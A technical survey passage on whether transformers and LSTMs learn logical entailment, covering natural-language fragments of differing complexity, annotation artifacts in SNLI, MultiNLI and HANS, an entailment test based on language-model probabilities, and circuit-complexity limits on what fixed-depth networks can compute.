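Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, varied the grammar instead. A fragment is a set of sentence patterns with exact logical meanings, and small additions to its grammar can make satisfiability much harder in the worst case. Their study covers four complexity classes, from easiest to hardest: NLogSpace (problems solvable with very little working memory), P, NP and ExpTime. Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time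 algorithm can solve ExpTime-complete problems, whether or not P equals NP.

For each fragment, the group generated 60,000 training problems of 15 to 30 sentences, about half of them satisfiable. Test problems used different nouns and verbs. Three pretrained transformers scored as follows, in percent:

| Fragment | Example | Class it is complete for | Electra | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
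| Basic | Every non-artist is a beekeeper | NLogSpace | 82 | 86 | 61 |
| Verbs | Every artist chases some beekeeper | NLogSpace | 96 | 95 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | P | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Negated relative clauses | Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter | NP | 91 | 91 | 60 |
| Verbs and "non-" | No non-beekeeper bewitches any non-artist | ExpTime | 82 | 79 | 62 |

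The scores don't follow the complexity classes. Electra and RoBERTa did better on the NP-complete fragment than on the basic one, and scores on the two NLogSpace fragments differ by 9 to 28 points. Both models scored lowest on the two fragments with "non-" nouns, which suggests that this form of negation lowered their scores more than worst-case complexity did. Nobody has tested this by adding and removing "non-" while keeping everything else the same.

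Accuracy on most fragments fell only slightly for problems of 30 to 45 sentences. But these problems were about as hard as the shorter ones, judged by the number of sentences involved in a contradiction, which averaged 3.58 in the longer problems and 3.50 in the shorter ones.

### Short proofs and long proofs

Schlegel and his co-authors therefore sorted the unsatisfiable problems by the length of the proof that a theorem prover found. They trained some models on easy contradictions and others only on those with proofs of at least 22 lines, in both cases alongside satisfiable problems. These are the average accuracies in percent over the five fragments and three models:

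| Contradictions in training | Test: satisfiable | Test: proofs of up to 12 lines | Test: proofs of 42 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 93 | 68 |
| Hard | 67 | 59 | 92 |

Both kinds of model did best on contradictions like those they had trained on. The difference was most extreme in the relative-clause fragment, where models trained on hard contradictions recognised 99% of contradictions with the longest proofs but only 33% of those with the shortest. A person who could follow a 42-line proof would be unlikely to miss a contradiction between three sentences. The high scores on long proofs also look less impressive beside the satisfiable column, because a model that labels too many problems unsatisfiable gets more contradictions right.

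This seems to conflict with the finding that hard training problems help on easy tests, but the two groups chose their hard problems differently. Sampling near the 50% point makes the ratio of rules to variables useless for predicting the answer, but keeps a mixture of proof lengths. Leaving out short proofs removes a class of contradictions from training, and may let a network identify contradictions by some feature of long proofs.

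The group also built problems around chains of a chosen length. For example, "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a carpenter" and "some artist is not a carpenter" contradict one another. Reversing the second sentence to "every carpenter is a beekeeper" removes the contradiction but barely changes the text. Random sentences then fill out the problem, much as distractor rules do in SimpleLogic.

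RoBERTa could handle longer chains than it had trained on, but not random problems. In the basic fragment, it scored 96% on the longer chains and 54% on the random problems, where always giving the more common answer would also score 54%. The constructed training problems cover every type of contradiction possible in this fragment, so patterns missing from the training data can't explain the failure.

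For the fragment with verbs, the corresponding score on random problems was 48%. This is less surprising, because the constructed problems contained only one of about half a dozen types of contradiction. Adding constructed problems from the basic fragment to the training data raised the score to 88%, so the missing types evidently caused most of the errors here.

### From one fragment to another

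If a network had learned what "every", "some" and "no" mean, much of that knowledge should carry over between fragments. RoBERTa's accuracies in percent were:

| Tested on | Trained on basic | Verbs | Relative clauses | Negated relative clauses | Verbs and "non-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 86 | 61 | 61 | 55 | 70 |
| Verbs | 79 | 95 | 78 | 54 | 85 |
| Relative clauses | 45 | 48 | 96 | 90 | 49 |
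| Negated relative clauses | 47 | 50 | 78 | 91 | 48 |
| Verbs and "non-" | 73 | 63 | 60 | 55 | 79 |

The model trained on basic sentences transferred substantially to problems with verbs, scoring 79%. About 90% of the contradictory problems in that set contain a contradiction that doesn't depend on a verb. The model trained on problems with verbs scored only 61% on basic sentences. Schlegel and his co-authors find this surprising, since most sentences in the verb problems have no transitive verb. But that model had never seen a noun prefixed with "non-", which could explain its low score.

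The fragment in the last column includes every sentence pattern in the basic one, yet the model trained on it did worse on basic problems (70%) than on problems from its own fragment (79%). This result is harder to dismiss than the others because the model had seen all the necessary words and patterns. What it learned must have depended partly on how the training problems combined them.

Richardson and Sabharwal report near-chance accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM, and an LSTM that Schlegel and his co-authors tuned specially for the basic fragment did no better than always giving the more common answer. As with the LSTM-based ESIM on RuleTaker, these results are weak evidence about the architecture, because only the transformers were pretrained. Even with pretraining, Richardson and Sabharwal's transformers trained reliably only after a preliminary round on 60,000 simpler problems.

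### Does a fragment's complexity predict how well networks learn it?

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, studied this question with five fragments, including one whose satisfiability problem is NExpTime-complete (NExpTime contains ExpTime). For each fragment, they sampled problems to locate the phase-change region, then took all their problems from settings where 35% to 65% were satisfiable. Fragments with verbs have two ratios to control, sentences per noun and sentences per verb.

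They trained T5 and DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer, on 120,000 problems from each fragment separately. They also trained T5 on all 600,000 together. Accuracies in percent were:

| Fragment | Class it is complete for | Average words per problem | T5, one fragment | DeBERTa, one fragment | T5, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | NLogSpace | 83 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Relative clauses | NP | 129 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.0 |
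| Verbs | ExpTime | 97 | 79.5 | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | ExpTime | 110 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Pronouns, as in "some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him" | NExpTime | 123 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 82.2 |

With separate training, accuracy falls as the complexity class gets harder. Madusanka and colleagues conclude that complexity has a noticeable effect, and that the difficulty of the language also matters because accuracy differs between the two ExpTime fragments. They suggest that longer texts also lower accuracy, but the problems with relative clauses are the longest and have the second-highest T5 score.

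The last column weakens the case that complexity class explains how hard a fragment is. Training on all five fragments reduced the gap between the easiest and the hardest from 18 points to less than 5, though their complexity classes had not changed. Madusanka and colleagues point out that simple sentences account for much of the inference even in the complex fragments, so examples from one fragment help with another. The amount of data also mattered. With only 120,000 problems divided among the five fragments, T5 scored between 68.0% and 74.1%.

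The two studies of fragments also disagree about which fragments are harder. Both test a basic fragment with the same sentence patterns and an NP-complete fragment with negated relative clauses. In the earlier study, RoBERTa scored five points higher on the NP-complete fragment than on the basic one, while in the later study T5 scored nearly eight points lower. Complexity class alone therefore doesn't predict how well a network will learn a fragment. The way the problems are sampled, the amount of related training data and particular features of the grammar can all matter more than complexity class.

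Models that did well within the phase-change region also did less well on larger problems. When Madusanka and colleagues tested the separately trained T5 models on problems with more nouns and verbs than in training, accuracy on the basic fragment fell from 88.3% to 75.0%, and then to 71.3% with more than 20 nouns and verbs. On the pronoun fragment, it fell from 70.1% to 64.3% and then to 58.0%. Even these last figures may overstate what the models had learned, because the ratios still partly predict the answer inside the region. For example, at a ratio where 65% of problems are satisfiable, a model that always answers "satisfiable" is right 65% of the time.

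The weak link between complexity class and accuracy is consistent with complexity theory. A class describes the worst cases as problems grow without limit, whereas these tests use random problems of modest size. Fortnow similarly notes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. If a typical contradiction involves only three or four sentences, a network can score well on a sample from an ExpTime-complete fragment without being tested on the cases that make the fragment hard.

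## Sentence pairs written by people

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program wrote the problems and computed the answers. For SNLI and MultiNLI, which together hold about a million pairs of ordinary English sentences, people wrote the hypotheses and chose the labels. LSTMs and transformers score well on both, but this is weak evidence that they have learned logical entailment, because a model can get most of the labels right from words associated with particular labels or from how many words two sentences share. According to one theory, a model could also learn entailment without labels, just by predicting text. In real language models, the test derived from this theory detects entailment better than chance, but mostly with the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

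### How people made the pairs

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, describe how they collected the 570,152 pairs of SNLI. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each:

| Label | What the new caption had to be | Example for "Two dogs are running through a field" |
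|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true | There are animals outdoors |
| Neutral | possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick |
| Contradiction | definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch |

Workers were told to use what they knew about the world, so the labels record everyday inference. The captions in the table's contradiction example contradict each other only if they describe the same scene. Logically, both could be true, since two dogs could run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. Bowman and his co-authors needed a rule about whether paired sentences describe the same event, because a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic if they do and is neutral to it otherwise.

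Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. The pair "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" got three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. People can reasonably disagree about captions like these, whereas a pair of formulas has one right answer.

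In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used almost the same procedure to collect the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI. The premises come from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. ESIM, the LSTM-based model that Clark and colleagues later tried on RuleTaker, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but 60.7% on the same test when trained on MultiNLI. Some of that gap must come from the peculiarities of SNLI's captions, but a model that had learned a general relation between sentences should have lost less accuracy.

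Word order matters little for SNLI. In the original experiments, an LSTM scored 77.6% and a model that added up word vectors scored 75.3%. Tran and colleagues got 77% on SNLI with a bag-of-words model, compared with less than 59% on their artificial logic task. The contrast is even stronger relative to simple baselines, because always giving the most common label scores 34% on SNLI, while a network that had learned only how common each relation is scored about 51% on similar logic data.

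A bag-of-words model can sometimes get a pair right for a good reason, because the inference from "dog" to "animal" is sound and depends mainly on the words. But such a model doesn't represent who did what to whom. All the models that Bowman and his co-authors analysed, including the LSTM, classified "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" as entailing "A man bit a dog".

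### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, and 53.9% of the MultiNLI pairs from the kinds of text used in training. Always guessing the most common label would get about 35% right on either. A hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label unless it is true or false in every situation, so the classifier must have been picking up habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

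Workers often wrote contradictions with "nobody" or "no", or claimed that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". For neutral captions, they added details or a purpose, which made the captions longer. The median neutral caption had nine words, while 60% of the entailed captions had seven or fewer. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the worked example in the instructions, which is shown in the table above.

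Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy pairs, which the classifier had got right, and hard pairs, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. They conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop supports this, but the models must also have used the premise, because a model that copied the classifier's guesses would have got every hard pair wrong.

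These clues come from how the data was collected, whereas the number of rules in Zhang and colleagues' logic problems predicts the answer because of how logic works. Better data collection could in principle remove them, as Evans and colleagues did with their sets of four formulas. Discarding the easy pairs afterwards is less effective. If we delete all the contradictions that contain "no", for example, the word becomes a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

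The problem extends beyond these two collections. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, so the models seem to produce some of the same clues.

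### Guessing from shared words

Other shortcuts need both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They built a test called HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, half of which produce pairs where this guess is wrong. The wrong guesses come in three forms:

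- **Shared words:** "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **An unbroken stretch of the premise:** "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **A complete clause:** "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

They trained four models on MultiNLI: ESIM, BERT, a model that only matches words, and a tree network called SPINN. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis does follow, every model scored at least 93%. The last three columns give the accuracy in percent where it doesn't follow and guessing would score 50%:

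| Model | MultiNLI | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Some of these sentences are hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they weren't making the models' mistake.

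Few pairs in MultiNLI would teach a model not to guess entailment from shared words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the training set that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation.

When the group added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, BERT and ESIM scored at least 99% on every part of HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same. The earlier failure was therefore mostly due to the training data, and both an LSTM-based model and a transformer could learn these distinctions. The models may have learned the distinctions only for these templates, so the group repeated the training with some templates withheld.

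Several templates are connectives of propositional logic in plain English. The table shows BERT's accuracy on them in percent, first after training on MultiNLI alone and then after adding HANS-like pairs from other templates. In the second case, both rows of each pair were missing from the added data:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | MultiNLI only | With other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
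| p, and q | one of the two | yes | 100 | 100 |
| p, or q | one of the two | no | 1 | 44 |
| Because p, q | p | yes | 100 | 3 |
| If (or unless) p, q | p | no | 50 | 100 |
| Although p, q | q | yes | 100 | 97 |
| If (or unless) p, q | q | no | 0 | 17 |

After training on nearly 400,000 pairs, BERT almost always judged that "p or q" entails q. It also rejected nearly every clause after "because", so its perfect score in the fourth row isn't a success either. It had apparently learned to reject any clause introduced by a word of this kind. The only words it partly told apart were "and" and "or". The remaining pairs may not have contained enough for BERT to learn the other distinctions, so these scores are better evidence of what it had learned than of what it could learn.

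Some of what BERT learned carried over to another group's sentences comparing two things, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### "Every" and "some"

Adding a word to a sentence can weaken its claim. "No dogs ran" entails "no small dogs ran", whereas "some small dogs ran" entails "some dogs ran". "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "every young person bought a ticket", because the phrase right after "every" can be made more specific and the phrase at the end more general. Linguists call a position upward if replacing its phrase with a more general one keeps the sentence true, and downward if replacing it with a more specific one does. They call this pattern monotonicity, which here refers to changes within a sentence, not to adding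 premises.

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) tests this with 5,382 sentence pairs. Most came from online workers who made one phrase of a sentence more specific, and the rest came mainly from linguistics papers. A program used the grammar to label the workers' 15,339 pairs. Three other workers then judged each pair, and all three agreed with the program on only 22% of them, partly because some of the sentences were unnatural. The group kept only those pairs, so their labels match both the strict definition of entailment and human judgement.

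Five models all scored below 55%, where guessing would score about 50%. BERT was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and the other four on SNLI alone. On downward pairs, every model did worse than always answering "entailment", which would have been right 63% of the time. This could be because added detail in the captions written for SNLI usually means "neutral", but in a downward position it preserves the truth. When Yanaka and colleagues added generated training pairs about monotonicity, the models improved on whichever direction was more common in the new pairs and got worse on the other.

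A model trained on SNLI may have seen too few downward examples to learn from, so Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues generated their own training data for *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020). They showed three neural models one quantifier with every kind of replacement, and every quantifier with one kind of replacement. For example, a model might see that "some small dogs ran" entails "some dogs ran", and that "no animals ran" entails "no dogs ran". It would then be tested on "no dogs ran" and "no small dogs ran". This is close to what Geiger and colleagues call a fair test, because the training pairs show both the direction of "no" and the relation between "small dogs" and "dogs".

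The models handled such new combinations when the sentences had the same structure as in training. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the structure changed slightly, for instance when a phrase like "near the shore" came first, even though all the words and phrases had appeared in training. That phrase has no effect on the entailment, so the models had tied their handling of "no" to a sentence pattern.

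All these results come from models of 2020 or earlier, most of them trained on one or two collections, so they don't show the limits of current models. Researchers still use these collections with newer models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reconsiders SNLI and MultiNLI as tests for large language models, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses MultiNLI and HANS. Researchers would need to interpret a high score from a current model cautiously, because the collections have been public for years and the model may have trained on the labelled pairs. New sentences with the same traps would be a better test.

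### What ordinary text could reveal about entailment

Large language models learn mostly by predicting text, without labelled pairs. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that such training can't teach meaning, because text alone doesn't show how sentences relate to the world. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, replied that text contains evidence of meaning because people have reasons for what they say. After "I have two cats", people rarely add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant.

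The simplest case is a speaker who picks at random among the sentences that are true of their situation. Suppose one third of speakers own a cat, one third own a dog, and one third have no pet. A cat owner can say "I have a cat", say "I have a pet", or stop. A dog owner can say "I have a pet" or stop, and a speaker with no pet can only stop.

The chance that a text begins "I have a cat. I have a pet." is then 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, the same as the chance that it begins with "I have a cat" twice. "I have a pet. I have a cat." also has a chance of 1/27, but "I have a pet" twice has a chance of 13/108. These chances differ because dog owners, whose situation is a countermodel to the inference from "pet" to "cat", can also say "I have a pet" twice. Merrill and his co-authors prove that, for speakers of this kind, x entails y exactly when x followed by y is as probable as x followed by x.

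Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so the main result uses a more cooperative speaker, who wants to be informative and brief. Having said x, this speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information in y given x − cost of y)

Information measures how much y helps a listener identify the speaker's situation, the cost could be the length of y, and α sets how much information matters. For such speakers, the test for whether x entails y is

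p(x y) / p(x end) = p(y y) / p(y end)

Here p(x y) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. If x entails y, the listener learns nothing new from y or from stopping, so the left side depends only on the effort of saying y and the effort of stopping. The second y on the right is certainly redundant, so that ratio depends on the same two quantities, and the sides are equal.

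In the original proof, the group also stated that the sides are equal *only* when x entails y. They later published a correction, because the equation can also hold when x and y nearly contradict each other.

The result shows that the information is present in the probabilities of an ideal model, one that gives every text its exact probability. Estimating those probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus is impractical for all but very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues calculate that four-word sentences would require a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test needs p(y y), the probability of a sentence followed by itself. People so rarely repeat a sentence word for word that training does little to make this estimate accurate.

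The group got the test to work on simulated text. They used a language with three situations and seven utterances, and a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two. Entailed pairs came much closer to satisfying the equation than other pairs did. The simulated language is much simpler than English, and the group doubted that the neural models of the time could pass the test on real sentences.

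### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. They turned the equation into a score:

log p(x y) − log p(x end) − log p(y y) + log p(y end)

In theory, the score is about zero if x entails y and higher if y adds something new. On four general inference datasets, including MultiNLI, the score was instead higher for entailed pairs. With the test reversed to match, the score separated entailment from the rest better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text, and leaving out contradictions gave similar results.

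Merrill and colleagues think the theory is wrong about people, who often write redundant sentences. They searched books, reviews, news and other text for sentences entailed by the previous five, and found that 0.24% to 1.88% were, depending on the source. Their ideal speaker would produce such a sentence about once in 100,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer who complains of a lemon in a beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

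Repetition for listeners who might have missed something doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because a version of the test that corrects for it still worked only in reverse. The group favors the explanation that people are more willing to state a conclusion after the reasons for it, because the reasons make it easier to understand. They call this account preliminary, since it doesn't specify when the effect should be strong enough to reverse the test. Systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also cause the reversal.

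Word overlap may be a simpler explanation for the results on the general datasets. An entailed hypothesis tends to repeat words from the premise, and a language model may assign it a high probability for that reason alone, which would be the HANS problem again. But overlap can't fully explain the results, because the reversed test also worked on pairs like "Olivia saw Mia", which entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". Each hypothesis repeats one name from the premise, and the two differ only in that person's role.

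For sentences with "and" and "or", the original direction worked better. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia", and the entailed sentence tended to get the lower score, as the theory predicts. The probabilities therefore carry information about entailment, but using it requires knowing in advance which direction applies to which kind of sentence. For that reason, the test can't show that a model has one general notion of entailment.

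## What networks can compute and what is found inside them

A network can learn entailment only if some setting of its parameters computes the relation and training finds such a setting. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand parameters that let BERT solve their definite-clause problems, but their trained models learned something else. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every size. Accuracy alone can't show how a trained network reaches its answers, so researchers have examined the internals of some small trained networks and found recognisable procedures for deduction that work up to a certain depth or number of variables.

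### A BERT that does forward chaining by design

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes at most n − 2 steps. Their proof gives explicit parameters with which the first layer rewrites the problem in a standard form and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining.

In the standard form, each rule sits at one position in the text and has four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a truth value and a signature, which is a list of about 60 numbers that identifies the statement. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions, so its conclusion counts as true from the start. The query Q becomes the rule "if Q, then Q" at the position where BERT gives its answer.

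Each reasoning layer first uses attention to look up whether a condition is already established. It compares the condition with the conclusion slots of all the rules, using the score

β × (similarity of the two signatures + ¼ × truth value of the conclusion)

The similarity is 1 for the same statement and less than ½ for different ones. A different statement therefore scores at most ¾β, the same statement marked false scores β, and the same statement marked true scores 1¼β. If the constant β is large enough, nearly all the attention goes to the highest-scoring statement, and the condition takes on that statement's truth value.

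The rest of the layer adds up the truth values of a rule's three conditions. If s is the sum, the new truth value of the conclusion is

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

Attention is never perfectly sharp, so a true condition may come out as low as 0.8 and a false one as high as 0.2. Three true conditions still add up to at least 2.4, which makes the result exactly 1. If any of them is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer removes the small errors from its own lookup, so they can't build up over a long chain.

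Take the bakery example again, with "the window is open" added to the facts, and ask whether the neighbours notice. The proof has three steps, so five layers are enough:

| Layer | Rule that newly applies | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, as this layer only rewrites the problem | the three facts: oven on, dough ready, window open |
| 2 | If the oven is on and the dough is ready, then the bread is baking | the bread is baking |
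| 3 | If the bread is baking, then the kitchen smells of bread | the kitchen smells of bread |
| 4 | If the kitchen smells of bread and the window is open, then the neighbours notice | the neighbours notice |
| 5 | If the neighbours notice, then the neighbours notice | the answer "true", at the output position |

Every layer checks all the rules at once. In layer 2, the rule about the neighbours has one true condition, one false condition and one dummy, so s is about 2 and the conclusion stays false. In layer 4, s is about 3 and the conclusion becomes true.

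Zhang and colleagues programmed these parameters into the standard 12-layer BERT, which then solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10 using only a small proportion of its parameters. The proof does not show whether training is likely to find the programmed values, and in their experiments training did not find them.

### Why a fixed number of layers is not enough for every problem

This construction needs another layer for each further step. Better-chosen parameters might reduce the number of layers, but there is a strong argument that no fixed number could be enough for all problems.

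The argument compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute with 0s and 1s. The gates are "not", "and", "or" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the longest path through the circuit staying the same length however long the input gets. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a constant number of rounds.

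Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text but not to store a long text in a single number. A layer mostly multiplies and averages such numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do at constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical network has.

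Deduction with definite clauses, on the other hand, is P-complete. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input length. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P, because a simple translation turns any problem in P into one of them. Definite clauses can express so much because they can describe a circuit of any depth. Give every gate one statement for "outputs 1" and another for "outputs 0". An "and" gate c with inputs a and b then becomes three rules:

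- If a outputs 1 and b outputs 1, then c outputs 1.
- If a outputs 0, then c outputs 0.
- If b outputs 0, then c outputs 0.

Forward chaining on such rules evaluates the circuit gate by gate. If a transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied could do this for problems of every size, deduction would be in TC⁰, and so would every other problem in P. Any calculation with an efficient step-by-step method would then need only a constant number of parallel rounds.

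Most theorists think that TC⁰ does not equal P, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the question as open. Many theorists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026, so the condition is worth keeping in mind.

If the precision doesn't grow with the input, as in real transformers, the conclusion needs no unproved assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is defined like TC⁰ but without majority gates. Taking a majority vote is a problem in P that is provably outside AC⁰, so AC⁰ can't contain any P-complete problem.

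These limits all concern what happens as inputs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may still solve small instances of such problems easily, as the hand-built BERT does. The limits therefore can't explain why a trained BERT failed on problems of depth 6 with at most 30 statements. Under the stated conditions, they do rule out the strongest sense of "has learned entailment", in which one fixed transformer answers correctly at every size without writing out intermediate steps.

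### More layers, or steps written out

A network could avoid this limit if its number of layers grew with the problem. The reasoning layers of the hand-built BERT all have the same parameters, so a network that repeated one such layer as often as necessary could follow a chain of any length. It would need more precise numbers for longer texts, because more irrelevant positions would draw attention away from the relevant ones.

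Wider layers are a poor substitute for more layers. Vompa and Tammet point out that, under the usual assumptions, a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any power of the problem size to solve the hardest cases. In their experiments, too, accuracy depended mainly on the number of layers.

Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit in a different way. Each symbol that the network writes becomes part of its input, and the network then runs again on the longer text. The number of consecutive calculations is no longer fixed by the number of layers. How much this helps depends on how many symbols the network may write before it answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results for an input of n symbols and logarithmic precision:

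| Symbols written first | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

They credit the last two rows to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal. The results in both rows assume an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the rest.

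For a problem of 1,000 symbols, log n is only about ten, so a few written symbols don't add much. But deduction with definite clauses doesn't need a very long text, because a network can write down one derived statement after another and can't derive more statements than the problem contains. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a more direct account of what each step adds. A transformer that may write T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, as long as T is at most a fixed power of the input length.

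Entailment between arbitrary formulas is harder because it requires deciding satisfiability. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* describes a hand-built transformer that decides satisfiability by writing out the steps of DPLL, a procedure that guesses a value for a variable, works out the consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. The transformer's parameters depend on the maximum number of variables and clauses. The number of steps DPLL needs may also grow exponentially with the number of variables, so this construction doesn't conflict with the table.

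Like the hand-built BERT, these results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters. They show that writing out steps can remove a limit on what it computes, but not that a trained model will write the right steps.

### What limits an LSTM

An LSTM takes more steps on a longer input, but its memory can hold only so much.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of recurrent networks that includes LSTMs. With logarithmic precision, these networks can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Some networks in the family can solve the hardest problems in L, and with much higher precision some can solve P-complete problems.

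L contains TC⁰ and is probably larger, so recurrent networks may be able to do calculations that are too sequential for a transformer. Merrill and colleagues trained several architectures on one of the hardest problems in L, deciding whether connections in a graph lead from one point to another. Only the recurrent networks of this family did well. Following one-condition rules from a fact to a query is a similar task, although how a problem is written can greatly affect a network that reads it only once.

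The analysis implies that an LSTM with logarithmic precision can't solve definite-clause problems of every size unless L equals P, which is another open question. A counting argument gives a limit that doesn't depend on that question. Suppose an LSTM reads a list of facts chosen from n possible statements, and then a query about one of the n. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. For any two of them, some query has different answers, so the LSTM's memory must be different after each list. That takes n bits, but with logarithmic precision the memory has only a fixed multiple of log n bits. The LSTM therefore fails on large enough problems even at reasoning depth 0, where a transformer only has to find the matching fact.

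The experiments are also far from this limit. An LSTM that stores 64 numbers of 32 bits each has 2,048 bits of memory, while recording which of SimpleLogic's 150 adjectives are facts takes only 150 bits. However, an LSTM that reads the query last also has to store the rules, which would take many more bits.

Nested brackets require memory in a similar way. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) studied strings with several types of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. A recurrent network with fixed precision needs memory proportional to that limit, because it has to remember the type of every open bracket. A transformer needs only two layers, and its memory at each position doesn't have to grow with the nesting depth. The first layer counts the open brackets at each position, and the second uses the counts to find the most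 recent bracket still open. But the transformer's precision has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

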